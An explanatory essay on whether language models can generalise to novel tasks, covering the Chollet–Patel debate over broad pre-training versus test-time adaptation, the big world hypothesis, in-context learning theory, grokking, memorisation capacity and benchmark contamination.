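# Can language models generalise to novel tasks? Pre-training on everything versus adapting at test time

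## What memorising, generalising and adapting mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one). ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train them on an enormous body of text, including much of the public internet, and the models can then answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems even when the exact request appears nowhere in that text. Researchers disagree about how the models do this. The training data may include such varied text that almost any request resembles something in it, but training may also produce abilities that carry over to kinds of tasks the data never contained. The answer affects whether developers should train models on still more data or build systems that adapt better to unfamiliar tasks.

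### What training sets and what use can change

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm compares it with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to improve similar predictions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, divides this work into stages. In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has not been specifically trained to be helpful. Post-training then refines the model. Developers may fine-tune it on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs they want and penalises the rest. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics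 and programming has helped to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. "Pre-training on everything" is a slightly loose name for the broad-training approach, since much of the training now comes after pre-training.

Developers usually freeze the weights before release, so a user's input doesn't change them. *Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents a memory system for AI agents, attributes the freezing to the cost and complexity of continual updates. If the weights stay fixed, all adaptation has to come through the model's input.

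Test-time adaptation is any process by which a system changes how it works in response to the task in front of it, whether or not its weights change. With its weights fixed, a model can pick up a task from instructions and worked examples in its prompt, which is known as in-context learning. A reasoning model's intermediate steps serve as working notes, because they become part of the text from which it predicts the next token. The harness, the software around the model, can also save notes outside the model and return them later. In *Memento-Skills*, the harness retrieves a stored skill for each new task, the frozen model applies that skill, and the system revises it based on the result. Test-time training updates the weights on data drawn from the task itself.

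### Addition as an example

There are 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. A system could store the sum of every pair and answer 47 + 38 by looking up the entry, 85. It could not answer 4,712 + 3,865 this way, because it has no entry for that sum.

Another system might store the carrying procedure children learn at school: add the units, write down the last digit, carry any ten to the next column, and move left. This system also returns 85, and it gets 8,577 for the longer sum even though it never saw either number in training.

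Suppose somebody invents an operation, ◊, and gives three examples: 14 ◊ 23 = 73, 40 ◊ 12 = 25 and 31 ◊ 31 = 26. Each result is the ordinary sum with its digits reversed, so 25 ◊ 16 is 14. The lookup table and the carrying procedure would both give 41. To get 14, a system has to assemble a rule during use that it did not learn in training.

An examiner who draws questions only from the range 0 to 99 will never tell the table from the carrying procedure. They agree on every one of the 10,000 sums, and a perfect score on 500 of them, or on all of them, fits both. The examiner has to ask about larger numbers, or else control the training. If the developers leave 47 + 38 out of training, the table has a hole there and the carrying procedure does not. Researchers have turned this idea into a definition, counterfactual memorisation, which *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization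 from Generalization* (2026) sets beside several rivals. In simplified form, for a training item x:

memorisation of x = (average score on x after training with x) − (average score on x after training without x)

A large difference between the scores with and without x in the training data means that success depended on having seen x. High scores in both cases mean that the model generalised. But the comparison requires training the model again without x, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

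Sometimes a model has too few weights to have memorised every answer. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a small network of an older type to add two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. There are about 10¹⁸ such pairs, and the network had roughly 2.5 million weights, so it cannot have stored the answers one by one. It may still not have learned to carry. They scored it digit by digit, supplying the correct earlier digits each time, and a good score on nine-digit numbers doesn't show how it would do on twenty-digit ones.

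Real models may also fall somewhere between the table and the procedure. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes language models as solving arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together favour the right answer. One neuron promotes the answers 250 to 259, and the paper links it to results between 240 and 270, among other patterns. Rules like this could work for many sums that were missing from training but still fail on much longer numbers.

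The AI researcher François Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that a person who learns to add memorises a program and then reapplies it. Patel thought that "learning" was the ordinary word for this. Both descriptions fit, because a system that has stored the carrying procedure can use it to solve sums it has not stored. A task is novel in the strict sense, relative to a particular training set, if that set did not contain the procedure for solving it. New numbers or words are not enough, so 4,712 + 3,865 is a new case of an old task. Of the three abilities, only working out ◊ meets this standard, and only if no training document taught the same trick.

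Language models can do something close to this. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, showed six models of 7 to 14 billion weights sums whose answers were all one too high (1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5), then asked them to complete another. All six picked up the altered rule to some degree with their weights unchanged. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and the two strongest models were nearly perfect after eight. The researchers traced a mechanism in one of the models, Gemma-2, that appears to compute the ordinary sum, detect the mismatch with the answer in each example, and apply the same correction to the new question. When they replaced the output of six attention heads (components that move information from one place in the text to another) with their output from ordinary addition, the model went back to adding normally and its accuracy on the altered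 task fell from 86% to zero.

So the model did build a new procedure during use, by combining a stored one with a correction it took from the prompt, but the step was small. The paper also calls the task "likely unseen or highly underrepresented" in the pre-training data, which is a reasonable guess but not a verified one. On single-digit sums, Gemma-2 reached only 33% with four examples and needed sixteen to reach 86%, whereas a person might need two or three.

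### Skill, and how cheaply a system acquires it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence. Skill is how well a system performs a given task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new situations differ from the old. Suppose two systems begin with the same knowledge and end with perfect scores on ◊, but one needed three examples and the other three thousand. They are equally skilled at ◊, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

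Chollet says experimenters can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. Extending the addition table to numbers up to 999 gives it a million entries. It then covers a hundred times as many questions but is no closer to working out ◊. Chollet's own example is a table that matches each new situation to the most similar stored one. With a dense enough sample of situations, it could master any video game without gaining any ability to generalise.

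He also separates novelty for the system from novelty for its developers. Had the engineers known that ◊ was coming, they could have generated a million reversed sums for practice. The system would still meet new numbers in the test, but the engineers would have done the adapting. In the formal part of the paper, a network-training algorithm counts as the "intelligent system" and the trained network as a "skill program", its frozen product. By that definition, a language model with fixed weights is a skill program. But the paper was written before in-context learning became familiar, and a model that works out a new rule from its prompt seems to be more than a frozen product. Chollet does not claim that his definition is the only correct one, and a firm that wants its invoices processed may reasonably care only about skill, although the difference starts to matter when the invoices change.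 The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he has since compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to places the network does not reach.

### Where the training data ends

In statistics, a distribution is the source from which examples come, with the probability of each. For example, sums of two random numbers from 0 to 99 form a distribution. If developers hold 47 + 38 back from training and use it as a test, the question is unseen but still in-distribution, because it comes from the same source. Sums of four-digit numbers are out-of-distribution for a system trained only on numbers from 0 to 99, and so is ◊.

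A language model's training data mixes many sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, writes the mixture as

P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M

where each P is the distribution of one source (computer code, say, or news articles) and each α is its share of the whole. Users then bring the model tasks from some other distribution, Q. Anyone who knew the sources and shares could at least ask how far Q lies from them. Outsiders seldom know either, and so a model can look robust merely because a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, resembles its training data.

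*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of AI developers, gave companies an average transparency score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of the drop may be due to new indicators and newly assessed companies. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about.

Publishing the training data would not fully settle whether a task is new to a model, because nobody can tell by inspecting data at this scale what counts as the same kind of task. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by working at a small scale. It trains a model from scratch on simple machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then introduces typos, which are almost certainly unlike anything the model has seen. This gives a clear boundary between familiar and new, but tests only a very narrow kind of novelty.

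Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the training data. Exact copies are fairly easy to search for, but rewordings are harder to find. For example, a story about a girl with 47 marbles who receives 38 more has the same answer as "47 + 38 = ?" but shares almost no text with it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such "semantic duplicates" in all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

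The 100% figure depends on a broad definition of a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes more general problems with the same solution. By that rule, a lesson on carrying counts as a duplicate of every sum in the table. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have done many times. The finding shows that the exercises are ordinary at least as much as it shows that test items leaked into the training data. Either way, a high score on them is poor evidence that a model can handle a novel task.

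### The two positions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for broad training in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said developers do not need to cover every skill, because a model trained on a wide enough range of data learns to generalise beyond it. Chollet argues that no training set can anticipate a changing world, so a system must adapt when a new task arrives in order to cope with novelty.

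These two views partly agree. Amodei points to how well models can learn from a long context after training, which is adaptation, and Chollet accepts that adapting requires stored knowledge. They still disagree about how far the adaptation from broad training can go, and whether it needs some further mechanism.

Researchers cannot determine that from test scores alone, so they have tried to control or reconstruct what a model had seen. Some train models on data they know completely. Others change the details of familiar tasks, trace answers back to training documents, or use problems and facts that appeared only after training had ended. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles and games meant to be new to every test-taker. Studies of adaptation measure how much a system improves when it updates its weights for each task, or when it keeps them frozen and relies on context, longer reasoning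 and tools. Researchers also use research problems that nobody had solved, whose answers cannot have been in the training data, though the methods may well have been.

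## The argument that no training set can cover a changing world

When Patel interviewed Chollet in June 2024, Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, were launching a million-dollar prize for solving the ARC-AGI puzzles. Patel asked why it should matter whether a language model can solve puzzles that are new to it. He suggested that these models are trained on so much data that a task new to a person could be familiar to the model, and that a model trained on everything would never face a new task. Chollet answered that nobody can pre-train a model on everything it might encounter, and gave two reasons.

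### Too many tasks, and a world that moves

His argument from coverage is about the number of tasks:

1. There are infinitely many possible tasks.
2. Any training set is finite, so even one with millions of tasks contains about zero percent of them.
3. A system that only stores solutions can solve only the tasks it has stored, and close variants of them.
4. Such a system will therefore fail on almost every possible task.

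His argument from change is about time:

1. The world changes every day.
2. Developers collect the training data before anyone uses the system.
3. Some later tasks will therefore depend on things that nobody could have put into the data.
4. A system that cannot learn during use will fail on those tasks, however much data it started with.

A training set can fall short because the world changes or because there are too many cases to record, and either problem can occur without the other. An office that handles 200 kinds of form could record the right treatment of each, and its coverage would be complete until the tax authority introduced a new form. The rules of chess stay the same, but the game has far more positions than any table could hold. More varied data narrows a gap in coverage, whereas change calls for learning during use or frequent retraining. Even monthly retraining leaves the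 model up to a month out of date.

Chollet supports the argument from change with an example from evolution. Many insects, he said, get by without learning because their genes hardwire a suitable response to each stimulus. If the human environment had been as predictable, he argued, evolution would have found the ideal fixed program for people too. People are instead born knowing little but able to learn fast, and Chollet takes this as a sign that their ancestors faced too much change for a fixed program to work. This overstates the contrast between insects and people, since honeybees learn the colours and scents of flowers, but it is still plausible that learning is useful when surroundings vary within a lifetime. However, evolution also had only past environments to work with, and by Chollet's own account it produced a brain that copes with new ones. Training on the past can therefore evidently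 produce a system that learns, at least when the training is natural selection.

He also limited the argument, telling Patel that memorisation can automate "almost anything" in a static distribution. He compared intelligence to finding a route across the map in a strategy game, where fog hides some regions and the player knows others only as they used to be. A player with a complete and current map could memorise the best route between every pair of points and would never have to think. In real life, some regions are unexplored and others have changed since we last saw them.

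### Patel's objections

Patel asked whether most jobs might be static enough for memorisation. Chollet said that many potentially were, and that automating them would be valuable but would not be intelligence. Earlier he had said that every hour of a person's day contains novelty, and that an employer who had unknowingly hired a language model as a programmer would notice "probably on the first day". He had also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years. These answers are consistent only if jobs differ greatly in how much novelty they contain, and neither man had a measurement of this.

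Patel also pointed out that people need practice to learn mathematics. Showing a child the axioms of set theory doesn't produce a mathematician, and students practise algebra for years before they reach calculus. Chollet agreed that reasoning needs memory, because people build new procedures from pieces they have already learned. He distinguished two things that people call reasoning, which are running a stored template with new values and assembling a new program from parts when no stored template fits. Patel had offered a school problem: of 30 students, one-fifth are 12, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11, so how many are some other age? The answer is 30 − 6 − 10 − 3 = 11. Patel thought this took reasoning about fractions and context, while Chollet thought it took one template, which subtracts several fractions of a total from that total.

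Patel and Chollet came closest to agreeing on whether larger models learn more general procedures. Patel argued that storing one program that does many jobs takes less space than storing a separate program for each, so a model should learn more general skills as it grows. He cited grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later begins to generalise. Chollet accepted much of this. He said that a model has a fixed number of weights and must compress what it learns, so it mostly stores reusable pieces of programs and builds each new program from old pieces. He agreed that this is generalisation. When Patel asked why it should ever stop, Chollet replied that a neural network is "a big parametric curve", a function whose shape depends on adjustable numbers, and that such a curve generalises only near its data.

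That reply is weaker than it seems. A small network with suitably chosen weights can add numbers of any length by carrying, and it is a parametric curve like the rest. It is uncertain whether training finds such weights. Chollet argues that gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting the weights, needs examples packed densely across the whole range of situations. He would rather search through combinations of program pieces until one fits. This may take only one or two examples but an enormous number of attempts, so he would use a neural network to suggest which pieces to try.

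Some of Chollet's replies were hard to test. When Patel mentioned that Gemini 1.5 had translated a language with fewer than 200 speakers after reading a grammar book and dictionary in its prompt, Chollet supposed that the model had found the required template somewhere in its training data, which nobody could disprove without access to that data. His claim that models could decode a Caesar cipher only with the most common letter shifts was much easier to check. He also said he would change his mind if he saw many cases of a model adapting on the spot to tasks that were truly new relative to its training data.

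Patel reported that his more optimistic friends also thought scale was not enough. They expected developers to add reinforcement learning that rewards successful chains of reasoning, and thought this would be fairly straightforward once pre-training had supplied the knowledge. Chollet expected it to be the hard part. The first widely used reasoning models appeared within months, so the optimists were right on the narrow question of how soon developers could build them.

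Doubts about scale were common at the time. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report on the future of AI research. The Decoder noted that 67% of the respondents worked in academia and 53% were in North America. TechSpot reported that in early 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at any intellectual task. Even if this forecast is correct, it would not settle the dispute between Patel and Chollet, because a model could handle many novel tasks and still fall short of AGI.

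### A world of a hundred operations

A small invented world makes it easier to see what the two arguments prove. Suppose every task is a chain of five operations on a list of numbers, such as reversing the list, sorting it or doubling each entry, and there are 100 operations to choose from. The figure is realistic in one respect: Chollet told Patel that programs built to solve ARC puzzles by search tend to use 100 to 200 such primitives. The number of possible tasks is

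100 × 100 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10,000,000,000

A few chains have the same effect as others, since reversing a list twice does nothing, but that hardly matters here. If developers train a system on a million of these tasks, chosen at random, they cover 0.01% of the total. A lookup table would fail on the remaining 99.99%, and a training set a hundred times larger would still cover only 1%.

However, the operations that make up the tasks recur often. A million tasks contain five million operations, so each of the 100 distinct operations appears about 50,000 times.

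| Piece of a task | Possible pieces | Average appearances in training |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 100 | 50,000 |
| Two in a row | 10,000 | 400 |
| Three in a row | 1 million | 3 |
| Four in a row | 100 million | 0.02 |
| The whole task | 10 billion | 0.0001 |

A system that has learned each operation separately and can run them in any order has had ample practice for all 10 billion tasks, even though nearly every task it meets is a new combination of those operations. It still needs to perform each step reliably. At 99% accuracy per operation, it completes about 95% of five-step tasks but only 82% of twenty-step tasks.

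The system also has to know which operations to run. The prompt may name them, but if it gives only examples of inputs and outputs, as an ARC puzzle does, the system has to find the right chain among 10 billion if it is five operations long, or among 10²⁰ if it is ten. If a good sense of what to try narrows each of the five choices from 100 operations to three, only 3⁵ = 243 chains remain. Chollet's hybrid of search and neural network is meant to narrow the search this way. In his view, the language-model approach to ARC has millions of building blocks but recombines them only shallowly, while search programs recombine a few blocks deeply.

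When the world changes and somebody invents a 101st operation, the number of possible five-step tasks rises to 101⁵, or about 10.51 billion. About 510 million of them, or 4.9%, use the new operation. A system that knows the old operations can still do the other 95.1% without learning anything more. The loss grows with the length of the tasks and the number of new operations. One new operation affects 18% of twenty-step tasks, and ten new operations affect 38% of five-step tasks. Some new operations can be built from old ones. The invented operation ◊, for example, was only addition followed by reversing the digits, so a system that knew both could build it from a few examples. An operation that no chain of old ones reproduces would have to be learned from scratch.

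Both of Chollet's arguments succeed against a lookup table, but the argument from coverage, as he stated it, fails against a learner of reusable parts. Training still covers almost none of the possible tasks, but this doesn't imply that such a learner will fail, because premise 3 is false of it. The argument from change holds in a weaker form that applies only to tasks that use something new. Neither argument can establish which kind of learner a language model is, or how long a chain of parts it can assemble without help.

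The example also treats all tasks as equally likely, but people request some more often than others. Suppose the second most common task is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on down the list, a pattern that word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow. A table of the million most common tasks would still hold only 0.01% of all tasks, but it would answer about 61% of requests. This partly supports Patel's suspicion that a great deal of work is static enough. It also means that a system can be useful every day and still fail badly on rare tasks.

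### Assumptions and small learners

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert published in the 1990s, can look like a proof of Chollet's case. If a yes-or-no question has ten possible inputs and a learner has seen the right answer for eight of them, there are four ways to fill in the other two. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets one of the two right on average across those four possibilities, the same as if it had flipped a coin. The theorems show that no learning algorithm beats any other when results are averaged over every possible way the unseen cases could turn out.

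But this average gives patternless worlds the same weight as orderly ones, and systems that adapt at test time do no better under it. A person who has seen three examples of ◊ also guesses the fourth no better than chance when the results are averaged over every rule that fits those three. The theorems show that a learner succeeds only if its assumptions suit the world it is in. In the world of a hundred operations, the useful assumption is that tasks share parts. The theorems don't establish whether a model acquires such assumptions from pre-training, or whether they will hold for later tasks.

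Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed proposed the "big world hypothesis" in 2024. The hypothesis, as given in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Sutton and Javed argue that faster computers do not close the gap, because the world grows more complex as computing power does. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton adds that the world must be more complex than any one agent because it contains many others. An agent can only keep a rough approximation of such a world, so it does best to fit that approximation to the part it is in and keep adjusting it.

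The interviewers objected that developers could generate unlimited synthetic data, and that some self-driving car companies already train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers had to build the simulator, notice where it differed from real roads and correct it. Chollet's distinction between novelty for a system and novelty for its developers applies here, since the engineers do the adapting. Sutton and Javed have a commercial interest in this argument because they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually.

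Sutton applied the hypothesis to language models in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He described the "dream" behind them as teaching an agent everything beforehand, so that it has nothing left to learn in use. An employee becomes useful, he said, by getting to know a particular corner of the world, including what their own colleagues like rather than what people like on average. This adds to Chollet's argument, because a client's preferences can be missing from the training data just because nobody wrote them down, even if they are neither new nor changing. Patel wondered whether such details could be held as context, while Sutton wanted them to go into the weights. The hypothesis implies that something must adapt, but not where the adaptation should be stored.

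*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve. If that is right, an agent trained on a rich enough series of simulations might carry its skills over to the real world with no further learning. An agent could learn the laws of motion this way, but it is harder to see how it would learn what a particular client wants.

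*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) states the big world hypothesis mathematically. It treats an agent as a program running inside its environment, so the environment is always larger than the agent. A pattern of cells can similarly act as a computer inside Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by simple local rules. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its score on a measure called interactivity, which is higher when the agent's behaviour grows more complex while staying predictable from past experience. Any agent that stops learning scores lower than it could. But the experiments measure interactivity as the improvement in prediction over a copy of the agent that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops learning can show no improvement by definition. The paper doesn't show how much worse a frozen model would do on work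 that people care about.

Zhang (2025), in *AI for the Open-World*, a doctoral thesis at New York University, comes nearer to combining the two sides. In a "closed world", such as one game or face recognition, designers have a clear measure of success and plenty of examples, and can repair faults one by one until the system is good enough. An open world has too many unseen tasks for designers to consider in advance. Zhang proposes that pre-training should give a system more features (properties it can detect in its input) than its training tasks require and keep them separable, and that the system should then learn from memory during use. He argues that ordinary training is poor at providing these extra features because it favours those that reduce error on the training data. In the world of a hundred operations, nothing would lead a system to learn sorting if its training tasks never required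 it, even if sorting became useful later.

### Whether training can teach a model to learn

If natural selection could turn experience of past environments into an ability to learn, pre-training might do the same on a smaller scale. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered an early mathematical account of how. They suppose that each training document has a hidden "concept" that governs what follows what. Biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to work out which concept it is looking at. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it can use the same ability to infer that the task is to give nationalities. In symbols, it averages over concepts:

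p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

Suppose a model has learned two tasks, giving nationalities and giving occupations, and initially assigns them equal probability. Suppose also that "German" has a probability of 0.8 after Einstein's name under the nationality task and 0.05 under the occupation task. That one example makes nationality 16 times as likely as occupation, and a second equally clear example makes it 256 times as likely. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples the model's prediction becomes the best possible, provided that the right task differs enough from the others and belongs to the family the model was trained on.

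That last condition is another form of the argument from coverage. If a task has a prior probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the prior. Xie and colleagues checked this by training small models on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. The models learned from examples in the prompt when those examples came from the same five concepts. A 16-layer model reached 85% accuracy where a four-layer one reached 60%, which supports Patel's point about size. When the examples came from five concepts outside the family, a four-layer model failed to learn from them. Variety alone was not enough either, since random training data containing every possible transition between tokens had no concepts to infer and produced no in-context learning. Xie and colleagues suggested that a model that learned general operations, such as copying or reordering,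 might apply them to content it had never seen them combined with. Such a model would again be a learner of reusable parts, but they did not test this.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that a model can learn to solve tasks it was not trained on. Each task was defined by a hidden list of eight weights, and each output was a weighted sum of the input's values plus random noise. The model saw up to 16 input-output pairs and had to predict outputs. When trained on up to about 64 lists, it behaved as though no others existed, doing very well on those and badly on new ones. Its behaviour changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Beyond that point, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the weights from the examples and works for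 any list. This happened even though a predictor restricted to the training lists would have scored better on the training objective.

There are infinitely many possible lists, so the model had seen zero percent of them in exactly Chollet's sense, yet it could solve new ones. This shows that tiny coverage does not make failure certain. It is a much weaker answer to his wider claim, because one procedure solves every task in the experiment and training strongly favoured learning it. By the strict definition of a novel task, the new lists were further cases of a task the model had already learned.

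Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the switch as a trade-off between fit and simplicity. They compared small models in three settings, including this kind of regression, with two ideal predictors: one based only on the tasks seen in training, and one based on the whole range from which those tasks came. A model's behaviour was close to a weighted mixture of the two, and the weights depended on how well each predictor fitted the training data and how complex it was. Memorising is simple and accurate when there are few tasks, but it becomes more complicated as their number grows, and the models then favour the general method. With a middling number, the models generalised first and then drifted back towards memorising as they kept training on the same tasks.

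## Experiments on models whose training data is fully known

Raventós and colleagues knew which regression tasks were absent from their model's training data because they had generated all of it. Many researchers use this design. They write a program that produces examples, train a model from scratch on some of them, and test it on the rest. They can also choose how much the test differs from the training data, from a new pair of familiar numbers to a different kind of rule. The drawbacks are that the tasks are artificial and the models are usually thousands of times smaller than commercial ones.

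### How a memorised table can become a rule

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, studied modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 + 5 is 2. They used a "clock" of 97 numbers and trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with about 400,000 weights on half of the 9,312 possible division problems. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs did not show that 5 comes after 4. The network answered nearly all the training problems correctly within 1,000 training steps, but did no better than chance on the others. Its accuracy on these held-out problems barely moved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

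The network never generalised on one operation, x³ + xy² + y, within the training budget, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. In a related task, where training used about 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point of the table from the training data increased the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network had not learned to carry. It treated numbers as angles:

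1. For some whole number k, it places each input on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents it by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does the same for b.
2. It combines these values to find the point for the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine. Passing a full turn brings the point back round, so the wrapping takes care of itself.
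3. For each candidate answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It does this for five values of k at once and adds the results. The candidate with the highest total is the answer.

Take 100 + 50, which is 150 and wraps round to 37. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. The five values that this network used separate them easily (the network also gives each wave its own weight, which the table leaves out):

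| k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 |

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Its predictions got much worse when they removed any one of the five waves, and improved when they removed everything else.

Nanda and colleagues could then trace when the method had formed. During the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built the circular method, although its held-out score stayed poor. It then shed the memorised answers, and held-out accuracy jumped only at this stage, after a long and gradual change inside the network. They attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty that keeps pulling the weights towards zero, because the circular method needs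 smaller weights than a stored table. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. However, the division network of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay over a much longer run, so the penalty is not always necessary.

Chollet told Patel that grokking is an instance of the minimum description length principle, which holds that the shortest program that fits the data will generalise best. Writing out the 3,831 training answers in the addition experiment takes about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits each, while an instruction to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more takes a few hundred. Chollet called the process "memorization plus regularization" and agreed that it leads to generalisation. His account fits what Nanda and colleagues saw, although small weights correspond only roughly to a short description. The result is also narrow,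 because the network had been trained on all 113 numbers and learned one operation on them, so the held-out sums were new examples of the same task.

A rule inside a network can be hard to recognise. Researchers who looked for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication found a confusing mixture of every frequency, and suspected a messier method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the confusion to the order in which the numbers were analysed. Modulo a prime, every number except zero is a power of a single base, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents. Modulo 7 with base 3, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When the numbers are ordered by exponent, the same few clean waves appear. Failing to find a general rule inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none. There is also not always a single rule to find. *Uncovering a Universal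 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier work in which different training settings produced different methods for the same addition task.

Models can also generalise without memorising first. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on modular division and timed how fast each size could memorise an equal amount of random data. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to store the training set. Larger models memorise faster, and grokking began at roughly the size where models could memorise faster than they could generalise. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic. The long delay in grokking seems to depend on the training setup, and a model that shows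 no delay may still have found a general rule.

### What a model has room to store

A language model cannot memorise all of its training data if the data contains more information than the model can store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how much of a string a model had memorised by how many fewer bits they needed to encode it using the model's predictions. Across models of 100,000 to 20 million weights, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a million weights could thus hold about 5,100 such strings.

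Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. If the figure of about 3.6 bits per weight holds at that size, the model can store about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the text. Ordinary compression would not shrink the text enough to fit. That is still enough space for several thousand books, so a model can store a great deal word for word without storing most of its training text. The number of bits per weight also varies with the set-up. Song and Ye measured only about 0.8 in their small arithmetic models.

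When Morris and colleagues switched to real text, their models memorised small training sets. Performance on new text got worse as the amount of data approached the model's capacity, then improved once the data exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common. With the largest training sets, the models completed passages they had trained on no more often than unseen passages. A model can therefore reproduce a text without having memorised it, because some text is predictable.

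Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found that models generalised before they memorised. Other researchers conclude the reverse, that models memorise until they are full and then generalise. Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers on an invented language with six categories of ten words each and a fixed order for the categories. A model that has learned only the vocabulary needs 35.4 bits to encode a six-word sentence, and one that has learned the grammar perfectly needs 20.9. A model can go below 20.9 only by memorising particular sentences. In all three transformers, the number of bits needed for both training and held-out sentences fell towards 20.9 from the start. Much later, the two larger models went below 20.9 on training sentences and got worse on held-out ones.

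These results may be compatible. Morris and colleagues mainly compared models trained on different amounts of data, while Wang and colleagues followed single models through up to a million training steps on the same small set. A model trained repeatedly on a small set may learn the pattern first and the individual items later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues saw models drift back towards memorising at intermediate task diversity, which fits this explanation.

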